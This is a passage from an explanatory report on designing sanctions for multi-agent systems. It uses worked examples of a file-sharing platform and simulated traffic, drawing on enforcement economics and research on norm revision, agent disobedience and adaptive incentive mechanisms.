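The parking result should carry over to agents most easily. An agent that compares expected gains and losses has no reason to react to a penalty that nobody can collect, whatever a parking ticket means to people. The gradual decline in diplomats' compliance could carry over too, if agents learn from experience. An agent that starts out cautious may lower its estimate of q after repeatedly refusing uploads without consequence.

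The information account of the day-care result also applies to agents without human feelings. Suppose the file-sharing platform has announced no penalty, and agents believe that each refusal carries a 5% chance of expulsion, which they value as a loss of 200 units. Refusing gains them 4 units, less than the expected loss of 10, so they upload. The platform then announces a penalty of 2 points, each worth 1 unit, and the agents conclude that this is the worst that can happen. Refusing now adds only 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 to their expected loss, so they all refuse. Removing the penalty would not restore their belief that they could be expelled. A designer could prevent this by stating that expulsion remains possible, provided the agents believe it.

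Crowding out through guilt requires an agent that has a motive to help others and gives that motive less weight when a price appears. An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of attributes cannot do this, even if one of the attributes is other agents' welfare, because a fine does not change the weights. A person who directs a software agent may well react as the Haifa parents did and tell it to pay the fine and carry on. Language-model agents are harder to classify because they learn from human writing in which fines and favours carry their usual meanings. Only experiments on the models can show whether they react to a fine as people do.

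## What a failing sanction costs, and why raising it can cost more

A sanction that fails to stop violations still hurts the agents that receive it. On the file-sharing platform, the 10-point penalty leaves 60 of every 100 requests unmet, and the platform still deducts points from agents that refused and from some that did not. To judge whether a heavier penalty would be better, a designer has to add up all these losses.

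### Counting the loss

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, start from the benefits people get from their behaviour. They then subtract what people spend on avoiding harm, the harm they cause anyway, the cost of catching violators and the cost of punishing them. For a single norm, the natural comparison is with a system in which every agent complies and nobody is punishing anyone. Relative to that, the loss is

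L = n × (h − g) + R + W + M

- n is the number of violations.
- h is the harm each violation does to others and g is the violator's gain, so h − g is the net harm.
- R is the value that sanctions on violators destroy.
- W is the value that wrongful sanctions on compliant agents destroy.
- M is the cost of monitoring.

Some economists doubt that a violator's gain should count as a benefit to society. Leaving it out makes each violation look worse, which justifies more deterrence. On the platform, violators gain by saving bandwidth. That gain seems as legitimate as anyone else's, so the figures below include it.

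R and W depend on where the value goes. When a driver pays a €100 fine, the council gains €100, so economists usually treat the payment as a transfer that costs society nothing. When someone goes to prison, nobody gains what the prisoner loses, and the state also pays for the prison. But officials spend money collecting fines, and people who dislike risk suffer from the prospect of a large fine as well as from paying it. If each fine costs k to impose, Polinsky and Shavell would add k to the fine so that violators take that cost into account. And if the payer and the recipient value money differently, the payer's loss won't equal the recipient's gain.

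Sanctions on software agents can be transfers or pure losses. A forfeited deposit is a transfer if the platform gives it to whoever needed the file. Slowing an agent's connection may benefit nobody, which would make it a pure loss. Deducting reputation points is harder to classify, because no other agent receives the points, but if low scorers wait longer for files, other agents wait less.

### Three sanctions compared

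Suppose the platform destroys everything it takes in sanctions, and each of the 100 agents receives one request. As before, 60 agents value a point at 0.1 and 40 value it at 1. The platform sanctions half of all refusals and, by mistake, 5% of uploads.

With the 10-point penalty, the 60 agents refuse. Each refusal benefits the agent by 4 and harms others by 10, so the net harm is 60 × 6 = 360. Half of the refusers lose 10 points, which they value at 1, for a loss of 60 × 0.5 × 1 = 30. The 40 agents that upload value 10 points at 10, and 5% of them are penalized by mistake, for a loss of 40 × 0.05 × 10 = 20. The total is 410.

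A penalty of 90 points makes everyone upload, so there are no violators left to punish. But the mistakes continue, and each now brings a penalty nine times as large. The 40 agents lose 40 × 0.05 × 90 = 180 and the other 60 lose 60 × 0.05 × 9 = 27, a total of 207.

Now suppose the designer finds a temporary cut in download bandwidth that every agent would count as a loss of 10. Refusing to upload would add 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 to an agent's expected loss, more than the gain of 4, so all the agents upload. Mistakes cause a total loss of 100 × 0.05 × 10 = 50.

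| | No sanction | 10 points | 90 points | Bandwidth cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net harm from refusals | 600 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from sanctions on violators | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from wrongful sanctions | 0 | 20 | 207 | 50 |
| Total loss | 600 | 410 | 207 | 50 |
| Loss for each of the 40 agents | 6 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss for each of the 60 agents | 6 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The totals leave out the cost of monitoring, which is the same under all three sanctions because the platform inspects 50 requests under each. Monitoring does affect the comparison with having no sanction. If each inspection cost 4 units, the platform would lose 610 in total under the 10-point penalty, slightly more than if it dropped the penalty and let everyone refuse.

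### When a heavier penalty makes things worse

Raising the penalty from 10 points to 90 halves the loss, but a smaller increase can make it worse. Until the penalty reaches about 89 points, where the 60 agents start to comply, each point above 10 destroys 5 more units of value and prevents no refusals. At 50 points the loss is 610, which is worse than having no sanction, and at 88 points it is 800. A designer who raised the penalty gradually would see the loss grow steadily and might well give up just before the penalty started to work.

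Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of prison sentences explains this pattern. Making a sentence slightly longer helps only by deterring more people. For each person newly deterred, society avoids the harm of the offence and the expense of a prison term. The gain that person gives up cancels out, because for someone on the verge of complying it equals the pain of the sentence they avoid. But everyone who still offends serves longer. On the platform, no agent is on the verge of complying at 20 or 50 points, so the increase has drawbacks and no benefit.

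A penalty that achieves full compliance can cause a greater total loss than one that fails. If only 20 of the 100 agents valued a point at 0.1, the total loss under the 10-point penalty would be 170, made up of 120 in net harm, 10 from punishing violators and 40 from mistakes. Raising the penalty to 90 points would increase the loss to 369, with 80 × 0.05 × 90 = 360 falling on the other 80 agents and 20 × 0.05 × 9 = 9 on these 20. The increase reduces the total loss only if at least 40 agents are hard to deter, because its benefit comes from those agents while most of the loss it adds falls on the others.

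The result also depends on how much each refusal harms others. If that harm were 6 instead of 10, the total loss would be 170 with the 10-point penalty, 200 with no sanction, and still 207 with the 90-point penalty. The designer would then do better to tolerate every refusal than to stop them all with the 90-point penalty.

The ranking also depends on how often the platform makes mistakes. If it wrongly sanctioned 9.5% of uploads instead of 5%, full compliance would require a 99-point penalty and lose 433, compared with a loss of 428 with a 10-point penalty. If it made no mistakes, the heavy penalty would cause no loss, because the platform would never have to carry out the threat. Polinsky and Shavell see this advantage in punishing only people at fault when punishment is costly, and they note that mistakes reduce it.

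So the designer might gain more by reducing mistakes than by looking for the ideal penalty. When every agent uploads, the platform wrongly flags only 5 uploads in 100 as refusals. Suppose reviewing those five cut the rate of wrongful sanctions to 1% without letting real refusals through. The loss at 90 points would fall from 207 to about 41, so each review would be worth doing if it cost no more than 33 units.

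All this assumes that sanctions destroy the value they take from agents. If deducted points were a pure transfer, the 10-point penalty would lose 360 and the 90-point penalty would lose nothing. If the bandwidth cut destroys all the value it takes, it still beats the 90-point penalty as long as deducting points destroys at least about a quarter of the value taken. The cut also works only if every agent minds losing bandwidth. If the designer has guessed wrong about that too, the cut will fail as the points did.

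### Who bears the loss

Agents that obey do worst under the failing sanction. Sixty refusals do 600 units of harm, or 6 per agent if it spreads evenly. An agent that refuses recovers 4 of those 6 units and expects to lose 0.5 in sanctions, so it ends up 2.5 worse off than under full compliance without punishment. An agent that uploads recovers nothing and ends up 6.5 worse off. It would lose only 6 if the platform had no sanction and everyone refused.

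At 90 points, the same 40 agents bear 180 of the 207 units lost, although 10 points were enough to make them upload. They have no reason to start refusing, since that would now bring an even larger penalty, but they may leave. Polinsky and Shavell point out that wrongful punishment discourages people from taking part in worthwhile activities. Suppose access to the platform is worth 4 units per request to each agent. The 40 agents expect to lose 4.5 from mistakes, so the heavier penalty drives them out, and they take their files with them. The other 60 expect to lose 0.45 and stay.

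Agents that stay may put too much effort into protecting themselves, which Polinsky and Shavell call excessive precaution. For an agent that values each point at 1 unit, removing the risk of a mistaken 90-point penalty is worth 4.5 units per request, so it might send every file twice or store proof of each delivery. If the penalty were 10 points, removing the risk would be worth only 0.5 units.

A heavy sanction imposed by mistake can also turn a compliant agent into a violator. Suppose an agent has 95 points, each worth 1 to it, and is wrongly penalized 90. It has only 5 points left to lose, so refusing adds at most 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 to its expected loss, and from then on it refuses. A mistaken 10-point penalty would have left it with 85 points and plenty of reason to keep uploading.

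Raising one penalty can push agents towards a worse violation. Suppose an agent can also answer a request with a junk file. This saves it the same 4 units as refusing, but others lose 30. The platform detects junk files as often as refusals and deducts 60 points when it does. While the penalty for refusing is 10 points, the 60 agents prefer to refuse. Once it is 90, refusing adds 4.05 to their expected loss and sending junk adds only 2.7, so all 60 send junk. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for keeping penalties higher for worse acts, so that people who offend anyway choose the milder act. The designer could raise the penalty for junk files too, but any agent that the platform wrongly accused of sending junk would then lose more.

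### When agents should pay and proceed

Over-deterrence occurs when a penalty is so heavy that it stops violations that do more good than harm. Suppose an agent that values points at 1 is in the middle of an urgent job and would gain 15 by refusing to upload, while others would lose 10. At 10 points the agent refuses, since its extra expected loss is only 4.5. At 90 points the extra expected loss is 40.5, so the agent uploads, and the group is 5 units worse off than if it had refused. An agent in the same position that valued points at 0.1 would still refuse at 90, so over-deterrence also affects mainly the agents that were easiest to deter.

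Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, proposed a rule for deciding whether to discourage an act or charge for it. According to *The Carrot and the Stick*, a 1985 summary of his article in the journal *Regulation*, he defines a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden and a price as money charged for doing what is permitted. A price makes people take the harm to others into account but leaves the choice to them. Under his rule, officials should use a price if they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best, and a sanction if they know what people ought to do but cannot easily measure the harm in each case.

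The platform's designer originally knew what the agents ought to do, because every upload benefited others more than it burdened the uploader, so a sanction was appropriate. If gains varied from request to request and the designer could not observe them, but knew that each refusal harmed others by 10, a price would be better. The designer could charge about 22, the penalty that makes the expected loss from refusing equal to the harm. This matches Polinsky and Shavell's account of liability, in which the state needs to know only the harm to fine people for all the harm they do, but must also know what they gained to fine only those at fault.

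A price should be a transfer if possible. If the agent with the urgent job pays 22 in money and the money goes to the others, the group still gains 5 from the refusal. If the platform takes 22 reputation points and their value disappears, the group loses a further 10 units on average and ends up 5 worse off. Sanctions that destroy value can be good threats, but they make poor prices because agents that behave as the designer wants still trigger them.

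Setting a price also requires knowing more about what agents value than setting a sanction does. A sanction only has to be heavy enough, though too heavy a sanction causes the problems described above, while a price has to be right for each agent that faces it. No number of points is the right price for both an agent that values a point at 1 and an agent that values it at 0.1. At 22 points, the first agent expects to lose 10 for a refusal, which equals the harm, but the second expects to lose 1.

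The 60 agents in effect already treat the 10-point penalty as a price, and a very low one, much as the Haifa parents may have treated their fine. Cooter argues that moderate changes in a sanction usually make little difference, because the penalty for crossing the line between permitted and forbidden is so large that most people stay well clear of it. Moving the line affects them more. The 60 agents don't react to moderate increases either, but that is because the penalty is far too small to matter to them. A regulator who saw no reaction to a larger fine therefore could not tell from that alone whether the fine was already more than enough or nowhere near enough.

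### Obeying the norm and missing the objective

The calculations so far assume that the platform benefits when agents upload. A designer often cannot be sure that a norm helps, so full compliance may be worth little. Large enough sanctions always produce full compliance in the ring-road model, but Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that full compliance does not guarantee the system-level objectives.

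In one case from their ring-road simulations, full obedience to the speed limit was necessary but not enough to meet the council's objectives. Four types of driver were equally common, the speed limit was 8 metres per second, and cars had to keep a gap of at least 1 metre. Each norm could carry a sanction from 0 to 3, and at 3 no driver had a reason to violate it. The researchers tried all 256 combinations of sanctions across two traffic conditions. Only 6 gave at least a 90% chance of meeting the objectives, and the speed limit helped only when every car obeyed it. Sixteen of the combinations set the speeding sanction at 3 in both conditions, so at least 10 of those must have fallen short of 90%. The 16 differed only in the sanction for driving too close, so a council that looked only at speeding would have seen perfect obedience and could not have told what was wrong.

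In an earlier simulation, described in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, Dell'Anna and colleagues imposed the norms directly, which largely removed the question of deterrence. In their model of a German city, the norms determined how junctions worked and which navigation service the self-driving cars used, though those cars followed its routes only 80% of the time. The council wanted average trips to take less than 2.5 times the ideal time, with fewer than four accidents a day. Of the 84 arrangements of norms they tested, the best had a 54% chance of achieving both, and 69 had less than a 37% chance. The navigation norms did not apply to nine cars in ten, so this is better evidence that norms can be too weak for their purpose than that obeying them does harm. In either case, heavier sanctions would not have helped the council.

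## How to tell from behaviour that a sanction is mis-specified

A record of violations usually shows that an agent broke a norm but not why. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), for example, a language model judges violations from the norms and a list of one agent's recent actions. It is told to focus only on those actions, and it scores 1 for a clear violation and 0 for none. An agent that broke a norm because it doesn't mind the penalty therefore gets the same score as one that could not have obeyed.

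In an open system, a designer can't fill this gap by assuming that all agents decide in the same way, because agents of different designs could join the same platform. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews some designs in which agents violate a norm only when they cannot comply, and others in which they compare expected utilities, taking possible sanctions into account.

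Any guess about what agents value implies a limit on how often they can be expected to break the norm, so the designer can test the guess by comparing that limit with how often they actually break it.

### How many violations the assumed preferences allow

Dell'Anna and colleagues derive such a limit in their ring-road study. They represent a car's preferences as a ranking of options, each consisting of a speed, a following distance and the budget the car would spend to have them. One car may rank options by cost and never pay for speed, while another may rank them by speed and distance, whatever the cost. A third may put speed first while it costs no more than 1 and money first above that.

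A car rules out any norm-breaking option whose sanction exceeds its budget. If at least one of its favourites among the remaining options breaks a norm, the car has a *reason to violate* that norm, though it may still obey. For example, a car that likes fast and slow driving equally has a reason to speed when speeding carries no sanction, but it may drive slowly anyway.

The simulations use four types of car. Two of them like driving fast and close to the car ahead. One of these would pay up to 2 to break each norm, and the other up to 1. The remaining two types would pay nothing, so any sanction makes them obey. They behave differently from each other only when violating is free, in which case the "brave poor" car speeds and the cautious car drives slowly.

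The upper bound on violations is the share of cars with a reason to violate:

upper bound = d₁ × r₁ + d₂ × r₂ + d₃ × r₃ + d₄ × r₄

Here d is the share of cars of each type, and r is 1 if that type has a reason to violate and 0 otherwise. Dell'Anna and colleagues calculate the bound for three populations, rounding up to whole percentages.

| Sanction | Uniform | Mostly compliant | Mostly violating |
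|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the uniform population, each type makes up a quarter of the cars. In the mostly compliant one, 75% are cautious, and in the mostly violating one, 75% would accept a sanction of up to 2. The other three types share the remaining 25% equally, at about 8.3% each. The 17% arises because two of those small groups still have a reason to violate at a sanction of 1.

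The actual rate can be much lower than the bound. With no sanction, every car in the mostly compliant population has a reason to speed, but the cautious 75% drive slowly anyway. Heavy traffic can also keep cars from speeding.

The violation rate should never exceed the bound if the norm is what Dell'Anna and colleagues call well defined, meaning that agents with no reason to violate it are able to obey it. They give a minimum speed of 70 km/h as a counterexample. Even if every driver wants to obey, dense traffic may force some cars below 70 km/h, so the violation rate can be above zero when the bound is zero.

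### A violation rate that is too high

Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that their estimates of the cars' preferences are correct, so they use the bound to choose sanctions and not to check the estimates. They suggest that a regulator with only partial information could refine a rough bound by watching violations. The bound could also be used to test the estimates, although they do not propose this. Under their model, if agents break a well-defined norm more often than the bound allows, the assumed preferences are wrong.

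Suppose the council believes that its population is mostly compliant and sets a sanction of 1. On a road with 40 cars, at most 7 should speed. If 24 do, or 60%, either the council has misjudged the cars' preferences or some cars are unable to comply. A mostly violating population could produce this rate, but a uniform one could not, since at most 50% of its cars would speed. More generally, if every speeding car could have slowed down, at least 60% of the cars must be willing to accept a sanction of 1 or more.

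The council can look at when violations happen to check whether the cars were able to comply. A car can nearly always slow down, so inability probably doesn't explain speeding. It is a more plausible explanation for breaking the minimum gap, because another car may pull in ahead. If cars break the gap norm only in dense traffic, they may have no choice. If they also break it on a nearly empty road, they probably prefer to drive close.

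The test works in only one direction. Suppose the council assumes a mostly violating population, with a bound of 84%, but the population is actually uniform. At a sanction of 1, no more than 50% of the cars will speed. This is consistent with the council's assumption, because traffic could be holding the others back, so the council may keep using a heavier sanction than it needs.

Traffic can also hide the opposite mistake. If the council wrongly assumes a uniform population and sets a sanction of 2, the bound is 25%. In a mostly violating population, three quarters of the cars would speed if they could, but on a crowded road perhaps only 20% manage it, so the council would see nothing wrong until the road cleared. It should therefore run the test when as little as possible prevents speeding, such as on a quiet road in good weather.

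The test is also useless if the council knows nothing about the cars' preferences. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a regulator can then assume that every agent prefers to violate the norm, but this sets the bound at 100%, which no observation can exceed.

If the council can check only some of the cars, it also has to allow for chance. If 17% of all cars speed, the chance of finding 12 or more speeding in a random sample of 20 is less than 1 in 10,000, so 20 cars are enough to rule out the council's assumption when the true rate is 60%. Smaller gaps need more data. To tell a rate of 25% from a bound of 17%, the council would need to check roughly 90 cars for the gap to be twice its standard error. These must be different cars, because a car that is speeding now will probably still be speeding a minute later.

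### Whether the violations matter

A violation rate above the bound shows that the designer made a mistake, but not that stronger deterrence would help. To find out whether it would, the designer needs to know how violations affect the system-level objectives.

Dell'Anna and colleagues use a *Norm Bayesian Network* for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable that depends on the variables pointing to it. Theirs has three kinds of variable:

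- Context variables describe the surroundings. On the ring road, they are the density of vehicles and whether there is an obstacle.
- Norm variables record whether agents obeyed or violated each norm, or whether it was switched off.
- Objective variables record whether the system met each objective, such as short trips or few halted cars.

The network's arrows run from the context to the norms and objectives, and from the norms to the objectives. The monitoring system supplies the data. One entry might record low density, an obstacle, a violated speed limit, an obeyed minimum gap, short trips and too many halted cars. The network learns from many such entries how likely the system is to meet its objectives for each combination of context and behaviour.

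The designer can then compare two probabilities for each norm in a given context:

P(objectives met | norm obeyed) and P(objectives met | norm violated)

A norm has positive *synergy* with the objectives if they are more likely to be met when agents obey it, and negative synergy if they are more likely to be met when agents violate it.

Suppose the file-sharing platform's objective is that agents finish their jobs on time. In 100 requests, 40 agents upload the file, and 36 of the jobs that need it (90%) finish on time. The other 60 agents refuse, and only 15 of those jobs (25%) finish on time, so the synergy is strongly positive. Refusals also account for 45 of the 49 late jobs, so reducing them could help a lot. If only 2 of the 100 requests had been refused, refusals would have had little effect on the total, even if each one was very harmful.

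These probabilities describe correlations, so they can mislead if the network leaves out part of the context. Suppose that requesters can always get a file elsewhere, so refusals do no harm, but agents refuse more often at busy times. In 100 requests at quiet times, 80 agents upload and 90% of jobs finish on time whatever the agents do. In 100 requests at busy times, 20 upload and 30% of jobs finish on time. Across all 200 requests, 78% of jobs finish on time after an upload and 42% after a refusal. The whole difference arises because agents upload more often at quiet times, so adding a context variable for busy times would remove it.

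Splitting the data by context leaves fewer observations for estimating each probability. With two norms and two context variables, each with two values, there are 16 combinations, and some may be rare. In their earlier work on switching norms on and off, Dell'Anna and colleagues wait until new data barely change the probabilities before revising anything. This assumes that the agents behave consistently in the meantime.

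They also sort systems into four states, according to whether average obedience and the probability of meeting the objectives are above thresholds the designer sets. A mis-specified sanction is most worth investigating when agents often violate the norms and the system misses its objectives. Even then, the designer should check each norm's synergy, since a violated norm with negative synergy is not causing the problem.

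When agents obey a norm but the system still misses its objectives, the problem is not weak deterrence. The system may do better when agents violate the norm, in which case a lighter sanction could help. If it does not, Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that the designers have probably overlooked some aspect of the system.

When agents violate a norm and the system still meets its objectives, the sanction may well be mis-specified, but strengthening it would do little good. The designer might do better to relax the norm and avoid the burden of punishing violations.

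The best state is obedience with success, which gives no reason to change anything, even if some agents, like the cautious cars, would obey without the sanction.

Average obedience can hide a mis-specified sanction. If every agent obeys one norm and violates another, the average is 50%, which may be above the threshold. The designer therefore needs to look at each norm as well as the overall state.

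The network can show that refusals are making jobs late, but it does not represent what agents value. It would give the same result whether the agents were indifferent to points, good at hiding their refusals or unaware of the norm.

### Clues in the platform's existing data

If a point were worth 1 to every agent, as the platform's designer assumed, the upper bound on refusals would be zero.

Some apparent refusals will still turn up, because the platform misreads one in ten of the completed uploads it inspects. If r is the true share of refusals, the share of inspected requests that the platform flags is

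f = r + 0.1 × (1 − r)

With full compliance, f is 10%, so if the platform inspects 50 requests, it should expect to flag about 5. Suppose it flags 32, which is 64%. Then r is (0.64 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 60%. Allowing for chance in a sample of 50, the true value of r is probably between 45% and 75%, so the designer can be confident that something is wrong.

Comparing these flags with reports from the agents that requested files can reveal hidden refusals. Suppose 60 in 100 agents refuse to upload. If they refuse openly, the platform flags 64% of inspected requests, and requesters report that 60% of files never arrived. If they disguise their refusals as dropped connections and the platform recognises only six in ten, it flags 36 refusals and 4 uploads in every 100 inspections. The flag rate falls to 40%, but 60% of files are still missing. Real connection failures and false reports could also produce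 such a gap, so it warrants investigation but does not prove disguise.

The designer should also look at which agents refuse. An overall refusal rate of 60% could mean that 60 agents always refuse and 40 never do, which suggests that the agents differ in what they value or can do. It could also mean that all 100 refuse 60% of the time, which suggests that something about the requests matters, such as file size or time of day. Ten inspections per agent are enough to tell these patterns apart. An agent that always uploads has about a 1 in 600 chance of being falsely flagged five or more times in ten inspections, while an agent that always openly refuses is flagged all ten times.

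Registration data can reveal agents that escape penalties by changing accounts. Some accounts become inactive soon after losing points, and new ones appear at about the same time.

### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the remaining causes, the platform can run a trial. It divides the 100 agents at random into five groups of 20. One group carries on as before, and each of the other four gets one change:

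- a notice that restates the norm and the existing 10-point penalty
- a penalty of 20 points
- a temporary bandwidth cut, which each agent would count as a loss of 10, in place of the points
- inspection of every request instead of half

The last three changes can deter agents only if the platform announces them, and an announcement also tells agents about the norm. The designer should therefore compare the other three groups with the group that gets only a notice. Otherwise, the designer could mistake the effect of the reminder for the effect of a heavier penalty.

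The table shows the share of agents that would refuse after each change, under seven explanations for the original 60%. The shares follow from the compliance condition, assuming a gain of 4 from refusing unless stated otherwise.

| Why 60% of agents refuse | Notice | 20 points | Bandwidth cut | Full inspection | Change that helps to identify the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They value a point at 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 60% | Different kind of sanction |
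| They value a point at 0.5 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Different kind of sanction |
| They disguise refusals | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% | Better detection |
| They don't know the norm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Notice |
| They gain 12 from refusing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Much heavier sanction |
| They cannot upload | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Removing the obstacle |
| They object to the norm | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Narrowing the norm |

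The results of changing the size of the penalty are hard to interpret, because agents that value a point at 0.5 and agents that disguise their refusals both start to upload when the penalty doubles. More inspection doesn't distinguish them either, because an agent that cares half as much about a likely penalty behaves like one that cares fully about an unlikely penalty.

Changing the kind of sanction separates agents that don't care much about points from agents that disguise their refusals. The bandwidth cut deters the first group, but the second still expects to lose only 2.5, so its members keep refusing.

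The bandwidth cut also separates agents that care little about points from agents that gain a lot by refusing. An agent that gains 4 and values a point at 0.1 needs a penalty of about 89 points, and so does an agent that gains 40 and values a point at 1. No experiment with points alone could tell them apart, but the bandwidth cut would stop only the agent that gains 4.

If the bandwidth cut works, the designer has good evidence that points were the wrong thing to take. If it fails, the agents may be unable to upload, or they may not mind losing bandwidth either, and the designer cannot tell which from this result. The designer would then need to try another sanction, or choose one that the agents have already paid or worked to avoid.

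Three of the explanations predict no reaction to any of the four changes. A bandwidth cut worth 30 would deter agents that gain 12 from refusing, since 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, but would have no effect on agents that cannot upload. If those agents comply under the same penalty once the platform allows more time or lets them send files in pieces, inability was the problem. Agents that object to the norm might refuse only certain requests, such as those for files they believe are stolen. If the platform exempts such files and the agents upload everything else, the objection was probably sincere.

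### How far to trust the trial

Groups of 20 can reveal only large effects. If 60% of agents refuse overall, chance alone could easily put 8 refusers in one group and 16 in another. The difference between two groups has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the designer should treat a difference of less than 30 points as weak evidence. A fall from 60% to zero would be obvious, but detecting a fall of 15 points would take about 85 agents in each group, which is more than the platform has.

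Collecting more requests from the same 20 agents would measure their behaviour more accurately, but it would not make them more representative of the other 80. The platform could instead try every change on every agent, one after another in random order. But earlier changes could affect later behaviour. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine ended, and agents on the platform might also remember how mild or severe a penalty was.

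The groups can also affect each other. An agent in the group with the heavier penalty might open a new account to try to join a different group. If agents upload more readily to those that have uploaded to them, a change that reduces refusals in one group will also reduce them in the others, and the measured effect will be smaller than the real one.

The designer should also change only one norm's sanction at a time. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that increasing one sanction never raises the upper bound on violations of any norm if agents have consistent preferences. With consistent preferences, for example, a car that prefers fast driving at a short following distance also prefers it at a long one. Without that consistency, the guarantee fails, and a heavier fine for driving too close might lead some cars to leave a longer gap and then drive faster. Speeding could then increase even though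 the speeding fine had not changed.

### Asking agents for their reasons

A designer can also ask agents why they broke a norm. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a system for collecting these reasons and responding to them. They separate unintentional violations from four types of deliberate disobedience:

- *Direct disobedience* is a violation for the agent's own benefit. The agent would rather nobody noticed, and it expects to escape the sanction or thinks the gain is worth it.
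- A *norm exception* has a justification, such as a driverless taxi speeding because its passenger needs urgent medical care.
- *Civil disobedience* is a public protest by an agent that wants the norm to change and accepts the sanction.
- *Trolling* is a public violation with no justification, by an agent that wants the sanction.

Their proposed system records every observed event and checks whether it broke a norm. If it did, the system compares the agent's reason with the evidence, assigns the violation one type and chooses a response. It waives or reduces the sanction for a justified exception. For civil disobedience, it normally applies the sanction but also logs the protest as a sign that the norm may need reform.

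Their example is a social network that prohibits explicit images, including images of breastfeeding and breast self-examination. Activists post them openly and accept being banned because they think the rule harms public health. An administrator who saw only the violation rate might conclude that the bans were too short, but the log of protests would give them reason to review the rule instead.

The activists in this example do mind the bans. Slavkovik and colleagues give one activist's reasons for protesting a total weight of 8 and the reasons for obeying a weight of 4, half of which comes from avoiding a ban. A severe enough ban could presumably make the activist obey. The platform would then have fewer violations, but it would lose the evidence that its rule was bad.

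To stop agents from avoiding scrutiny by claiming to act on principle, the system treats a violation as civil disobedience only if the agent makes it public, gives an explanation that fits the evidence, presents it as a protest and accepts the sanction. A violation that does not meet the conditions for any other type counts as direct disobedience.

This default makes sanctions harder to diagnose. Slavkovik and colleagues recognise that agents may be indifferent to punishment, as with a driverless car that always speeds because its owner wants to show that they are rich enough to ignore the law. They classify this as trolling and say that the sanctions need to change. But the 60 agents on the file-sharing platform don't boast about refusing, so their refusals would count as direct disobedience, as would those of agents that expect to escape detection. The recommended response is to apply the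 sanction and consider better monitoring. That would help with agents that hide their refusals but not with agents that don't value points. To tell the two groups apart, the designer would still need to change the kind of sanction.

Reasons are more useful for identifying inability and emergencies, because the enforcer can often check them. *PAVE* (2026) describes simulated characters that use a language model to assess how much they would gain from a violation and whether they have a compliant alternative before deciding whether to commit it. In one example, a character can legitimately cross on a red light to escape a fire because no compliant route reaches safety in time. If agents on the platform recorded similar assessments, an agent that claimed it could not upload would have to say what prevented it, and the platform could compare the claim with its connection data.

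An agent that doesn't mind losing points has little reason to say so, because the designer might then choose a penalty it does mind. It could claim a broken connection instead. Slavkovik and colleagues reject a claim if reliable evidence contradicts it, but often there will be no such evidence. They also assume that the institution classifies violations without error, leave appeals to future work and have not tested the system in an experiment. Until someone tests it, stated reasons are best treated as a guide to which change to try first.

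## Finding out what each agent cares about and tailoring incentives to it

A trial like the one on the file-sharing platform compares groups of agents and can miss differences within a group. Between 2010 and 2013, Centeno, Billhardt and their colleagues developed a mechanism that in effect runs a separate, continuous trial on every agent.

Centeno and colleagues assign each agent a program called an *incentivator*, which belongs to the institution running the system. The agent can act only through its incentivator. The arrangement comes from electronic institutions, where similar programs block any action the rules forbid. An incentivator lets the agent take any action, but tries to find out what the agent cares about and changes the consequences of its actions so that the agent prefers the one that is best for the system.

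Those changes can be pleasant or unpleasant. In Centeno and colleagues' example of a file-sharing network, a rich peer doesn't care about a higher fee, and a peer with a very fast connection doesn't care about losing some bandwidth. An incentivator that learned this could set a fee high enough to matter to the rich peer, or change something else.

### How an incentivator learns what moves its agent

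The mechanism uses the weighted-sum model of preferences, so the incentivator must estimate the weight its agent puts on each attribute of the environment. To do this, it changes one attribute as a consequence of an action and watches whether the agent takes that action. It doesn't use a questionnaire because nobody can make an agent in an open system answer one.

It keeps a score, Q, for each attribute it has permission to change. Each trial has four steps:

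1. The incentivator picks the attribute with the highest score. With a small probability ε, it picks one at random instead, in case it has overlooked something.
2. It picks a new value for that attribute in the same way, using a second set of scores.
3. It makes the resulting incentive available to the agent, which can look up the consequences of an action before choosing.
4. It records a reward R of +1 if the agent takes the promoted action and −1 if it does not, and updates both scores.

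The update rule is a simple form of Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards by trial and error:

new Q = Q + α × (R − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far one trial moves the score.

Sixty agents on the platform gain 4 by refusing an upload and value a reputation point at 0.1. The incentivator for one of them can offer either 10 extra points or a temporary increase in download speed, which the agent values at 10. Both scores start at 0 and α is 0.5. The incentivator happens to try points first. The 10 points are worth only 1 to the agent, less than the 4 it gains by refusing, so it refuses and the score for points falls to −0.5. Speed now has the higher score, so the incentivator offers it next. The agent uploads, and the score for speed rises to 0.5, then to 0.75 after another success.

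If the first offer of speed had been worth only 3, the agent would have refused that too. Speed would then have scored −0.5, the same as points, even though it was the right attribute and only the amount was too small. The incentivator can recover by trying larger amounts later, but the search could take a long time with many attributes and possible values.

The scores also reflect how often an agent responds to an incentive, rather than how much weight it puts on what is offered. If an agent takes the promoted action 75% of the time when the incentivator offers speed, the score settles around 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, whatever weight the agent puts on speed. The score is good enough for choosing an incentive, but it is a poor measure of how much the agent would give up for more speed.

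Some agents would have uploaded without an incentive. Centeno and colleagues acknowledge that an incentivator cannot tell when this is the case, and they assume that exploration will correct the problem. That seems doubtful, because such an agent uploads whichever incentive the incentivator tries, so every attribute earns +1. Occasionally offering no incentive would reveal these agents, but the published mechanism does not include this among the options it learns about.

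### Choosing which action to promote

The incentivator decides what the agent should do by simulating each action the agent could take and ranking the results by their utility to the system. The designer has to supply this simulation for each application.

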